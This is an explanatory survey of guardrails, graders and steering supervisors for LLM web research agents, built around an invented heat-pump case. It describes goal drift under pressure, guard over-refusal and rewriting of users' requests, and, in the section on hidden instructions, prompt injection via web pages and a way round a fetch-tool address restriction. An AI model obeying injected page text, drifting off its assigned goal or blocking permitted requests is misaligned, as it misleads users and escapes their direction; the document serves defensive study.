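# Guardrails and automated graders for keeping open-ended LLM web research agents on task

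## How a web research agent works and how it leaves its task

A web research agent is a large language model (LLM) that plans, searches the web, reads pages and writes a report through repeated tool calls, without a person directing each one. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called Deep Research, and there are also open-source versions. People give them questions that would take an analyst hours, such as how a market has moved or what studies have found about a treatment. The agents make many mistakes, and nobody can watch dozens of steps for every question, so developers add automatic checks. What a check can catch depends on how the agent works.

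### The loop

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Planning turns the request into a list of subgoals. For each subgoal, the model writes search queries based on the plan, the subgoal and all the evidence so far, so the contents of any page it has read can shape what it looks for next. Plans help, but Zhang and colleagues find them often brittle when the request is ambiguous, and a step that the model made up can carry errors into everything after it.

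*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a web research agent to three tools: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. A fetch returns the text of one page. After each call, the model receives the request again, along with its earlier actions and their results, and picks the next action. Many agents also write notes, because the pages soon exceed what a model can take in at once. One action together with its result is a step, and the full sequence from request to final answer is a trajectory. Stopping is also an action, so in this basic loop the model itself has to judge when it has read enough.

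An invented case, with invented figures, shows how this can go wrong. Someone asks an agent how and why heat-pump sales in one country changed over three years. The national heating association's website reports sales of 60,000 units in the first year, 90,000 in the second and 54,000 in the third. The association attributes the fall to a smaller subsidy, cheaper gas and a slump in house building. The agent takes 40 steps, starting with a sensible plan and ten steps that go well enough. Then a page about the subsidy mentions a reform of the electricity market. The agent searches for the reform and spends the next ten steps on grid charges, wind targets and carbon prices. When it returns to sales, it opens an installer's blog instead of the association's release. The installer gives the second-year figure, says sales then fell by 40 per cent, and blames the subsidy alone. The agent notes that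 sales fell *to* 40 per cent, which would be 36,000 units. Its report is fluent and full of citations, but half of it is about energy policy and the other half explains a fall to 36,000 units, when sales actually fell to 54,000.

### Why nobody can mark the report against an answer key

Yu and colleagues use the term "deep search" for agents that look for a specific fact, and "deep research" for agents that combine many sources into a report. Both kinds can use the same tools, but their output is checked very differently. If an agent is asked what year a firm opened its first factory, a program can compare the agent's answer with a stored one. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) makes the same distinction between existing tests. Closed-ended tests have standard answers, while open-ended tests set research tasks with no single definitive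 solution.

Two good reports on the heat pumps could differ in length, emphasis and which cause they put first. Some facts can be checked, such as the third-year figure of 54,000, but there is no reference text for the correct explanation, and a report can have every number right and still miss what the user wanted to know. Yu and colleagues ask for grounding in the sources, consistency across sources and completeness with respect to the request, all together, because a report can do well on one and badly on another. Any automatic check of an open-ended report therefore tests a chosen proxy for quality.

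### Where checks can sit

A guardrail is a check that can block, rewrite or halt what passes through a given point in the agent's work. A grader is a program or model that scores an output against stated criteria. Those criteria often form a rubric, a list of separate items that the grader marks as met or not met. A grader that is a language model is called an LLM judge. A score constrains the agent only if something acts on it, so giving the heat-pump report 55 out of 100 does not keep the agent on task if the score is only recorded. A verifier decides whether an answer, a claim or an action is right, sometimes by doing its own searches. One piece of software can fill several of these roles. For example, a verifier is also a guardrail if the report is held back when it fails verification.

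All of these checks make mistakes. A false accept is wrong or off-task work that a check lets through, such as the figure of 36,000. A false reject is sound work that a check blocks or sends back. This would happen if the agent had written 54,000 and a verifier refused it because it had found only the blog. Making a check stricter usually reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

The table follows the work from the request down to the reader.

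| Point in the work | What passes through it | Checks that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's question | Guardrail that stops or rewrites an unclear or forbidden request |
| Plan | The list of subgoals | Guardrail that compares each subgoal with the request |
| Search and reading | Queries, pages, notes | Guardrail on sources; supervisor that reads the trajectory so far and can redirect it |
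| Whole report | The finished draft | Grader with a rubric |
| Single claim | A sentence and its source | Verifier that compares the two |
| After a rejection | The verdict and its reasons | Loop that returns the work to the agent |

A check's position in the run determines how early it can catch a problem. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) train a separate steering agent to intervene during a run. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, they point out that execution can depart from a good plan, and that verification at the end may find this only after the agent has done most of its work. In the heat-pump case, the plan was fine and would have passed a plan check, while a check at the end would have caught the problem only after ten wasted steps and half a report that had to be discarded.

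### What goes wrong in recorded runs

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, January 2026) includes a detailed hand count of a research agent's errors. The researchers needed a list of typical failures to guide DeepVerifier, their verifier for research agents. They ran an open-source agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 90 tasks that required gathering information from the web. The runs took 2,997 steps in total, ranging from 2 to 156 steps each with a mean of 33.3. Slightly more than half ended in a wrong answer.

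For each wrong answer, two annotators compared the agent's run with a human's solution of the same task and recorded every point where the agent went astray, for instance by missing a critical piece of evidence or misreading an instruction. Merging their lists gave 555 error points. With about 46 failed runs, that is roughly twelve per failure, so a wrong answer seldom had a single cause. Wan and colleagues then sorted the points into five classes with thirteen subclasses:

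- finding sources, the largest class, in which the agent consulted the wrong evidence or relied on generic searches;
- reasoning, the next largest, which takes in premature conclusions, misinterpretation and overconfident or made-up claims;
- problem understanding and decomposition, where their rubric also places goal drift;
- action errors, such as a badly formatted call or the wrong tool;
- reaching the maximum number of steps.

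The last three often followed from an early mistake that had sent the agent down a long, unproductive path.

The taxonomy is useful, but the count of 555 is less reliable than it looks. On average, 63% of one annotator's points overlapped with the other's. Wan and colleagues call this relatively high agreement, and it may be for such open judgements, but the merged list also kept the points that only one annotator had marked. The annotators used the human solution as the standard, so they could have marked a different but legitimate route as an error. The study also covers only failed runs on tasks with answer keys, by a model several generations behind the current ones.

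Successful runs can contain errors too. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 trajectories by running three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks. They divided each trajectory into spans, which are stretches of work with one local aim, and had experts mark the spans that harmed the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later repaired did not count. At least one error span appeared in 67.7% of all trajectories and in 36.9% of those that ended in a correct answer. Typically, the agent makes an early claim without proper support, and later spans reuse it as if it were settled. This happens with the figure of 36,000 units. Once it is in the agent's notes, the agent assumes there was a collapse and searches for its causes.

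Wang and colleagues also corrected for how often each kind of work occurs. After that correction, the error rate looks fairly low for retrieval and is much higher where the agent makes decisions or finalizes its answer. This seems to conflict with the finding that most errors lie in finding sources, probably because the two studies count different things. An agent spends much of its time searching, so even a low error rate can yield many errors. Annotators who compare the agent's route with a human's will also mark poor choices of source that would not count as errors under the stricter rule about harm.

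On open-ended tasks, the distribution of failures is different again. The OPPO team built its list of failures from about 1,000 reports and placed over 39% of those failures in report writing, especially unsupported content that sounded professional, and over 32% in retrieval. Understanding the task was not the main difficulty there or in the heat-pump case, where the agent knew at step 1 what the user wanted.

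### Goal drift

An agent can know its task at step 1 and no longer be working on it by step 20. This movement away from the assigned goal is called goal drift, and it often happens through steps that each look reasonable. Shen and colleagues describe the mechanism as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. The agent looked up the electricity reform to understand the subsidy, and ten steps later it was studying the electricity market for its own sake.

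The most controlled experiments on drift were run in a simulated stock market rather than on the web. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the agent a portfolio manager, with each step representing one trading quarter. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the agent's context, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In one setting, the agent then received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more profitable rivals, which pressured it to pursue profit but never instructed it to change its goal. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a means to its real goal until the fund had reached a certain size, and then to switch back.

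Because every stock belonged to one camp or the other, a program could score drift from the trades alone. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that goes into stocks that fit the assigned goal. Drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}},$$

with negative values set to zero. An agent that puts 80% into fitting stocks when left in peace and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A companion score for drift through inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio still sits in the wrong stocks than in the undisturbed run.

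Pressure increased drift in all four models, whether the assigned goal was profit or emissions. With a plain prompt, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt named one goal and told the agent to ignore the other. This was not enough in the switching setting, where agents drifted more the longer they had spent on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally, through inaction, after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

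To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long stretch of a repeated token. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the instruction alone explains little. When they instead filled the agent's past replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the model imitates the pattern of its own history, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

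By March 2026 newer models had largely solved the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it again with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others, and found practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. They changed the score so that an agent could recover. If $S_t$ is the money in fitting stocks at step $t$, $M_t$ the money in the wrong ones and $T_t$ the total budget, then

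$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t},$$

which gives 0 for a fully loyal portfolio, 0.5 for an even split and 1 for complete drift.

The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both been steady on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Some others appeared to identify the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a long run with a switch of goals. How well a model obeyed the system prompt in a direct test was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B did well on that test and still inherited drift. A second simulation was set in an emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and drift was measured as the share of patient pairs in the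 wrong order. Most models recovered far better in that setting, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the environment.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to web research. Both studies list the binary choice between two goals as a weakness, and Arike and colleagues doubt that real agents would face such explicit and persistent pressure. A web page about heat pumps, for example, doesn't state which goal it serves. The inherited case seems closer to practice, because research systems often have one model search and another write up the results, so the writer may start from a history that has already drifted off task. Menon and colleagues advise monitoring the context closely when several agents share a long task.

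There is less evidence from actual research traces, but it is more direct. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 100 reports from each of two frameworks. It found goal drift in 51 reports from open-deep-research and 7 from step-deep-research. It also found content weakly grounded in the sources in 25 reports from open-deep-research and 80 from step-deep-research. The frameworks used different models, so these differences can't be attributed to framework design alone. GPT-5 had also written the open-deep-research reports, and the definition of drift included missed formatting instructions, so the 51 reports were not necessarily all on the wrong subject.

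### Three failures that look alike

When a long run ends in a disappointing report, the agent may have answered a different question, kept searching after it had enough information, or answered the right question incorrectly. These problems need different remedies, but the literature does not always distinguish them. Shen and colleagues, for example, illustrate goal drift with an agent that finds the actress it needs in its first search and then runs three more searches on the same film. That agent is stuck on a subgoal it has already completed, but it has not replaced the user's question with another.

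Over-searching mainly wastes resources and only secondarily affects accuracy. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as extra searching that uses too many resources for the resulting gain in correct answers. Under this definition, the threshold depends on the use, since a casual chat can stop early while legal research can hardly be too thorough. Training can make over-searching worse. In *SAAS* (2026), a model learned to search from a reward on final outcomes, and the share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about half.

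Telling an agent to stop sooner is a crude fix because it can also cut off useful searches. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents kept querying sources whose results they had themselves judged useless. Permission to answer without evidence made one small model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier, but it did so regardless of what it had found. On 55% of the questions whose source began to work after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result. Stopping too soon is also a common failure. Yu and colleagues found it in 75 of GPT-5-mini's runs on one search benchmark, but in only one of MiroThinker-30B's runs on the same tasks.

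A supervisor can use different signals to tell a stale search from one that has drifted off task. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) treats a sustained drop in new documents as the main sign of a stale search and near-identical consecutive queries as supporting evidence. To detect drift, it compares the current query with the original request, and it can intervene when the similarity is very low, even if the agent is still finding new documents. Counting new documents would not have revealed the heat-pump agent's drift during its ten steps on energy policy, because every page was new to it.

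The blog and the misread percentage are examples of the remaining failure. Both concern heat-pump sales, so a relevance test gives no grounds for rejecting them, and finding the errors requires opening the association's release and comparing the numbers. The pages on electricity reform have the reverse problem, since they are off topic but may be entirely accurate. Of the 51 drifting reports in the Yu and colleagues sample, 30 showed neither unsupported content nor neglect of conflicting sources, and checking their claims against the sources would probably have passed most of them.

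## Guardrails on the request, the plan, the sources and the report

The simplest guardrails are ordinary code that checks a number, name or web address against a fixed rule and gives the same result every time. Such code cannot determine whether a plan suits the question or whether a source is trustworthy, so developers use language models for those checks.

### Rules that need no model

A limit on steps, tokens or money ends a run that might otherwise go on indefinitely. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, describes one version. The developer sets a maximum number of searches, and if Claude attempts another, it receives an error code instead of results. The limit applies regardless of what the earlier searches were for. A 22-step limit would have let the heat-pump agent spend ten steps on energy policy and then stopped it just as it returned to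 sales.

Developers can also require output in a fixed form. For each figure in the heat-pump report, the agent might have to supply the value, the unit, the year, the source's address and the sentence it relied on. A program can reject an entry that lacks a source or gives a word instead of a number. It would have accepted the incorrect 36,000, because the entry would have been complete. The form still helps a reader catch the error, because it shows the installer's "fell by 40 per cent" beside the agent's 36,000, and 90,000 less 40 per cent is 54,000. The form should also allow "not found" as an answer, or the agent may invent a source to pass the check.

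A list of permitted sites filters sources before the agent has read anything. With Anthropic's search tool, a request can carry a list of permitted domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both. If the developer's organization has its own list, a single request can narrow it but not widen it. Limiting the heat-pump agent to the national association and the statistics office would have kept out the installer's blog, but also any trade paper with a better explanation of the fall. If the list had included government sites, the pages on electricity reform would still have passed. In open-ended research nobody knows all the good sources in advance, so a strict list produces many false rejects.

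After the agent finishes its draft, a program can compare every cited address with the log of pages the agent opened. Made-up addresses are common enough to justify this check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers ten models on one set of research questions and three on another. Between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses were hallucinated, and between 5% and 18% did not lead to a working page. Deep research agents had the highest rates of hallucinated addresses. When the models could use a tool to check links and correct their own citations, the share of dead links fell by a factor of 6 to 79, to under 1%, though the benefit depended on how well each model used the tool. The paper also proposes letting an agent cite only pages it has visited.

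Testing whether a cited link works and checking the agent's log to see whether it opened the page catch different errors. The link test accepts a real page that the agent never opened. The log check rejects that page, but it accepts one that has disappeared since the agent read it, and it can wrongly reject a page that has two addresses because of a redirect. Neither test compares the page with the claim, which requires a verifier. For example, the citation for 36,000 would pass both tests because the installer's blog exists and the agent opened it.

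### Running alongside the agent or making it wait

Every check takes time, so the developer has to decide whether the agent waits for it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), describes both options for input guardrails, which check the user's request. If the request fails the check, an error called a "tripwire" halts the run. By default, the guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, which saves time, but the agent may already have used tokens or called tools before the run halts. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the check has finished. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work.

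If an agent only reads the web, checking the request in parallel wastes a few searches at worst. Checking the plan in parallel is less attractive, because the agent would spend that time carrying out the plan under review. Finished text can likewise be checked while the user reads it or before the user sees it. OpenAI's separate guardrails package has one example that streams text to the user while the checks run and another that holds the text back until they finish. With streaming, the user could have copied the figure of 36,000 into a presentation before the check failed.

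A guardrail also works only where the developer attaches it. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only on the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only on the agent that gives the final answer. If one agent searches and another writes, neither check covers the notes passed between them. Tool guardrails fill part of this gap by running before and after each tool call, where they can let it proceed, replace its result with a message, or halt the run. They apply only to tools the developer has written as functions, not to hosted tools. Ready-made web search is typically a hosted tool, so a developer who wants to check each page before the agent reads it may have to write the search function too.

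Guardrails can also fail in more mundane ways. In that separate package, as OpenAI described it in 2025, a guardrail that cannot run, perhaps because someone mistyped its model's name, reports no violation by default, and the work continues. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, a guardrail against maths homework trips when the request is *not* homework. The guide to human review has the same example with the correct condition. Developers would miss both faults if they never tested the guardrail on work it should reject.

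The SDK can also pause a run until a person approves a tool call. It saves the run's state, so the agent can resume where it stopped even if the person answers hours later. OpenAI intends this for actions with consequences, such as cancelling an order. A research agent takes few such actions, but a developer could use the same pause to show the user a plan before the agent takes 40 steps to carry it out.

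### The four stages of DeepResearchGuard

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, which uses language models as guards to review the request, the plan, the sources and the report. The team attached it to an open-source research agent from ByteDance. All four guards are blocking, so each stage receives only what the previous guard has reviewed.

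The guards on the request, the plan and the report share one design. Guard $k$ receives a text $m_k$, the context $C$ and a memory $M$ of earlier cases. A classifier $f_k$ assigns a category $y_k$ and a severity $s_k$. A policy $\pi_k$ then chooses an action $a_k$ and, where necessary, produces a revised text $m'_k$:

$$(y_k, s_k) = f_k(m_k, C, M), \qquad (a_k, m'_k) = \pi_k(y_k, s_k, m_k).$$

A severity 3 fault stops the run. If the fault is severity 1 or 2, a model rewrites the text and the run continues. Text without a fault goes through unchanged.

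**The request.** The guard checks for nine kinds of fault. Criminal intent, sexual content, hate and misinformation have severity 3. Privacy violations, profanity and tasks that would exhaust the system's resources have severity 2, while broken formatting and gibberish have severity 1. One published example is a request for a 50,000-word strategy for a fantasy sorceress, with at least 500 citations and versions in 200 languages. The guard rated it 2 and rewrote it as a request for 3,000 words and 10 to 15 sources. That seems sensible here, but it changes the user's task. Someone who really needed 500 sources would get a report that answers the wrong request, and later checks would miss this unless they compared the report with the original request.

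DeepResearchGuard's most direct check on staying on task is its review of the plan. One of its seven categories, "instructional deviation", covers plans that pursue an unrelated topic or ignore the user's constraints. These plans have severity 3, as do plans that break safety policy or rely on invented facts. The paper is inconsistent about what happens to them. In one place the guard discards the plan and stops, but in another it may ask for a new one. Faulty reasoning has severity 2, and vague or badly divided steps have severity 1.

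A rewritten plan may have at most five steps, and this limit can cause problems. In another published example, the user wanted an overview of chemotherapy and radiation therapy that focused on arguments that they do more harm than good. The guard replaced three vague steps with five concrete ones, which left no room for the toxicity data and critical views, the parts the user cared about most, or for the final synthesis. All three ended up as a note in the fifth step.

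Fixed rules first check each source's address for features such as a link shortener, more than 54 characters or more than four levels of folders. Many respectable pages break the last two rules, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there will be false positives. In their sample output, a ResearchGate address far longer than 54 characters is not flagged, so length alone is apparently not enough to flag an address.

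A model then reads the page, decides whether its content is harmful, and gives it 1 to 5 points each for helpfulness $s_h$, authority $s_a$ and timeliness $s_t$. The overall score of source $r$ is the average,

$$S_{rc}(r) = \frac{s_h(r) + s_a(r) + s_t(r)}{3},$$

and a malicious source gets the minimum. The guard does not remove any sources. It passes all of them to the model that writes the report, together with their scores and warnings, so everything depends on whether the writer takes notice.

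Averaging a page's scores is a poor way to keep an agent on task, because an irrelevant page can still score well if it is recent. In a published run about company travel and entertainment, a page on a travel photography competition received 1 for helpfulness, 2 for authority and 5 for timeliness, an average of 2.67. A price list for escape rooms received 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.33. In the heat-pump case, an official page on electricity reform that scored 1, 5 and 5 would average 3.67. Requiring a minimum score for helpfulness would prevent high scores for authority or timeliness from offsetting irrelevance.

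**The report.** The last guard uses the same categories as the first. It can block a report that contains hate speech and repair one with broken tables, but it has no category for a report that answers the wrong question. A model also scores the report from 1 to 5 for coherence, credibility, safety, depth and breadth, with instructions to consider how well it answers the original request. These scores appear in a summary for the user but do not block the report. They can also be too high. In the run on company travel, the 11 sources averaged 2.18 for authority, where 2 means dubious or minimal authority, but the report got 4 for credibility, which is defined as mostly authoritative sources. The model also rated a sample of 30 sources higher than 11 doctoral students did, with an average of 4.02 compared with their 3.38.

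**Referral to a person.** Each guard gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the system refers the decision to the user, who can accept, change or rewrite it. The threshold is normally 0.5. It rises to 0.7 if, for example, the previous stage had a fault of severity 2 or more, and to 0.8 after stronger warning signs, such as severity that increases from stage to stage. Between 45 and 94 of the 828 test queries led to a referral, depending on the model, and most of these referrals concerned sources. Elsewhere the paper gives a share of about 21%, which does not match these counts. The reviewers overruled the guard only once or twice in each run of the benchmark. Huang and colleagues conclude that the guard is usually right even when its confidence is low. But the reviewers saw only low-confidence decisions, so they could not catch errors the guard made with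 high confidence.

### How well it worked

To test the system, Huang and colleagues built DRSafeBench, a benchmark of 828 research requests. They took most of the requests from existing safety benchmarks and had a model produce the noisy, malformed and oversized ones. Of the 828, 200 are safe, and many of these are worded like attacks to test whether the guard wrongly rejects them. Another 200 tests cover the later stages, using plans, sources or reports that a model deliberately spoiled.

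Defence success is the share of risky items that the guard intercepts or revises, or that the unguarded agent refuses. Over-refusal is the share of harmless items that the system blocks. The table shows both rates with and without the standard guard, which runs on o4-mini, followed by three results from tests of single stages.

| Model | Defence success | Over-refusal | Sound plans wrongly flagged | Cases with at least one bad source found | Faulty reports missed |
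|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.65% → 53.98% | 3.98% → 6.02% | 17% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.37% → 60.96% | 13.49% → 6.75% | 58% | 24% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.66% → 58.07% | 15.18% → 6.63% | 33% | 16% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 32.41% → 53.73% | 13.73% → 6.51% | 17% | 12% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47.34% → 57.36% | 15.70% → 6.16% | 16% | 35% | 45% |

Defence success rose by an average of 16.53 percentage points, which Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe as an absolute increase in the version published at the ACL conference. Over-refusal fell by more than half for DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5 and by exactly half for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose for GPT-4o. The extra checks added about five to seven minutes to each query.

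Part of the gain may come from the definition of success. An unguarded agent can succeed only by refusing, while the guarded one also gets credit for rewriting. About a third of the faulty requests are merely malformed, noisy or too large. An unguarded agent that understands and answers a request full of typos gets no credit, even though it has done nothing wrong.

The over-refusal figures also need care, because Huang and colleagues seem to have divided by the whole benchmark, about 830 requests, instead of the 200 safe ones. Any rate out of 200 would be a multiple of 0.5%, but the published rates include 3.98% and 6.51%, and nearly all of them match whole numbers out of about 830. If the whole benchmark was the denominator, 6.51% represents 54 refusals, or about 27% of the safe requests. The same correction would raise defence success for o4-mini from 54% to about 71% of the faulty requests.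 The guard would then catch a larger share of faults than the published figures suggest, but also refuse a much larger share of safe requests.

The researchers added the guards to o4-mini one at a time to measure what each contributes. Defence success rose from 32.41% with no guards to 45.06% with the guard on requests, then to 48.43% after adding the guard on plans, 50.12% after adding the guard on sources and 53.73% with all four. The first guard accounts for well over half of the improvement. This doesn't prove that the other three matter less in ordinary research, where requests rarely need blocking. The faults in this benchmark are in the requests, and the later guards could catch only what the first one missed.

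Changing the guard model also affected the results. With o4-mini still doing the research, a GPT-5 guard reached 62.53% defence success and 5.90% over-refusal, while a GPT-4o guard reached 53.61% and 3.73%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between strictness and tolerance, which fits the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. But GPT-5 beat the standard o4-mini guard on both measures, so a better guard model can reduce both kinds of error.

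The results for single stages are worse than the overall figures suggest. Even with GPT-5, the system found a bad source in only 35% of the cases that contained one. The paper's text lists GPT-4o as the best, at 29%, but its table contradicts this. A model had created the bad sources by rewriting real pages into phishing lures, malware offers and similar content, with instructions to make the opening sentences overtly harmful. It left the addresses unchanged, so the rules about addresses could not help. The installer's blog, which is honest but badly worded, would be much harder to catch.

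The report guard missed 41% to 61% of faulty reports but seldom flagged a good one. The plan guard missed only 10% to 15% of bad plans, but its false rejects reached 58% of good plans with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That rate probably rests on very few plans, since each stage test had only 50 cases and the false-reject rates of 17%, 33% and 58% match 2, 4 and 7 out of 12.

All of this is indirect evidence about staying on task. DRSafeBench mainly measures whether a system stops harmful or defective content, and fewer than ten of its spoiled plans strayed from the user's instructions. Average report quality rose by 0.61 points on the five-point scale when all the guards were on, but a language model assigned the scores. Huang and colleagues credit the first guard with reducing off-task content. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better at every stage.

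The design also leaves a gap because its guards act only when work moves from one stage to the next. Huang and colleagues write that controlling the search itself, or checking that the stages are consistent with each other, would require a much more complex system. The heat-pump agent drifted during the search, where this design's only guard would have been the one that scores individual pages.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

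The heat-pump agent drifted off task without outside interference, but someone can also use a web page to redirect an agent deliberately. A language model receives the user's request, its own notes and the text of each page as one long sequence. Training makes the model likely to treat the user's words as instructions and the page as material to read, but nothing guarantees this. Someone who controls a page can therefore add text, perhaps hidden from human visitors, that tells the agent to research something else, recommend a product or pass on information from the conversation. This is known as prompt injection, and if it works, it causes goal drift towards a goal chosen by the attacker.

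The general remedy is to treat pages as data, so that the agent may take facts from a page but never instructions. At a minimum, the developer marks where the page begins and ends and tells the model to ignore any commands inside. This helps only as far as the model complies. A stronger arrangement limits what can happen after the model reads the page. For example, a separate model without tools could read it and return only a figure, a year and the supporting sentence, so that the agent with the tools never receives the rest. A false figure could still get through, but malicious text on the page would be much less likely to change the task.

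Restrictions on tools work the same way. Opening a page can leak information because the site receives the requested address. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can therefore use this tool to open only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned, not ones it constructs itself. Anthropic says some risk remains and suggests that developers worried about leaks turn the tool off, cap its use or limit it to known domains.

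Willison (2025), a software developer who examined the rule when it came out, found a weakness. The tool accepts any address in a user's message, but many applications paste outside text into those messages. An address planted in that text then counts as one the user supplied. The restriction works only if the developer keeps outside text out of the user's messages.

A second language model offers limited protection here, because to judge whether a page is safe it must read the same text as the agent. DRSafeBench does not show how serious this problem is, because it recorded whether the guard flagged the altered pages but not whether those pages changed what the agent did. Fixed rules, such as a cap on searches or a list of permitted sites, avoid the problem because they apply regardless of what a page says.

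## Supervising the agent during the search

A supervisor that monitors the run as it unfolds could have stepped in at step 12, when the heat-pump agent was starting to read about grid charges and had 28 steps left. Checks on the plan or the finished report could not have helped at that point. But the supervisor has to determine when to interrupt and what instructions to give. Constant interruptions take time and can disrupt an agent that is doing well.

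### The steering agent

The steering agent built by Shen and colleagues is a separate language model that does no searching itself. After each step it receives the question, the agent's actions and results so far, and the number of turns left. A short prompt asks whether the next action will strongly influence the final outcome. The answer is a single token, yes or no, and the system reads the probability of each:

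$$z = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}), \qquad v = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Shen and colleagues call $v$ the steering priority. It equals the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a priority of 0.75.

The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the chance of an intervention is

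$$p = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(v) - \text{logit}(\tau)\big),$$

where logit is the inverse of $\sigma$. A priority equal to the threshold gives a 50% chance. With a priority of 0.75, the chance is 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 25% at a threshold of 0.9, so the developer can make interventions rarer without retraining anything.

If the system intervenes, the same model reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, which the agent sees for its next action only. The model is prompted to be specific, for instance by naming the exact query to run. At step 12, a useful note would have been to search the heating association's site for sales in the third year. The yes/no estimate took less than 0.3 seconds on average, while the reasoning took about 30 seconds because it ran to some 1,800 tokens. This is a form of selective verification, in which a quick test selects the steps that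 get a slower check.

### How it learns where a note matters

Nobody labels steps as drift for this training. Shen and colleagues take a half-finished run and have the steering agent write four different notes for the next action. The search agent, which they leave unchanged, then continues twice after each note and twice without one. A program scores every final answer against the reference answer. Let $\bar{R}_{s,j}$ be the average score after note $j$ at state $s$, and $b_s$ the average without a note. With $G$ notes, the measured priority of the state is

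$$q(s) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\left|\bar{R}_{s,j} - b_s\right|.$$

The priority is the average amount by which a note changes the result, up or down. For example, if the runs without a note average 0.3 and the four notes lead to 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the changes are 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so the priority is 0.25.

Training then compares pairs of states from the same question and pushes the yes/no estimate higher for the state with the higher measured priority. The notes earn a reward when their results beat the group average, which includes runs without a note.

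The formula measures influence rather than drift. An agent can be far off task at a state with zero priority because none of the four notes would get it back on task. A state can also rank high when the agent is doing well, because a bad note would ruin the answer. Chance inflates the measure too, since averages over only two continuations per note differ randomly and the absolute value counts every such difference as influence.

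### What steering achieved

In the main experiment, the search agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 6,125 questions from seven question-answering benchmarks using an offline copy of Wikipedia. Shen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the steering agent, as a planner that wrote a plan before the first action, and as a verifier that could reject the finished answer up to three times. They trained all three the same way. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100. Without a supervisor, the agent scored 42.70 and took 6.4 turns per question.

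| Supervisor | Gain, untrained | Gain, trained | Turns, untrained | Turns, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Verifier | −1.1 | +2.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Steering agent | +1.8 | +6.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The untrained steering agent gained 1.84 points. After training, it gained 6.66 points and intervened 0.93 times per question. Shen and colleagues conclude from the untrained results that supervision during the run works better than planning ahead or reviewing afterwards. Their second measurement, in which a language model judged whether the answers were correct, weakens this conclusion. By that measure, the untrained planner gained 2.34 points and the untrained steering agent only 1.60, while the trained steering agent still led clearly with 6.77. The advantage therefore seems to come from the training at least as much as from the timing.

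When the trained agent intervened as often as possible, the gain reached 17.11 points. Qwen3-8B is the stronger of the two models, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so part of this gain may come from a better model choosing the queries. The main comparisons don't show how well Qwen3-8B would have done searching alone.

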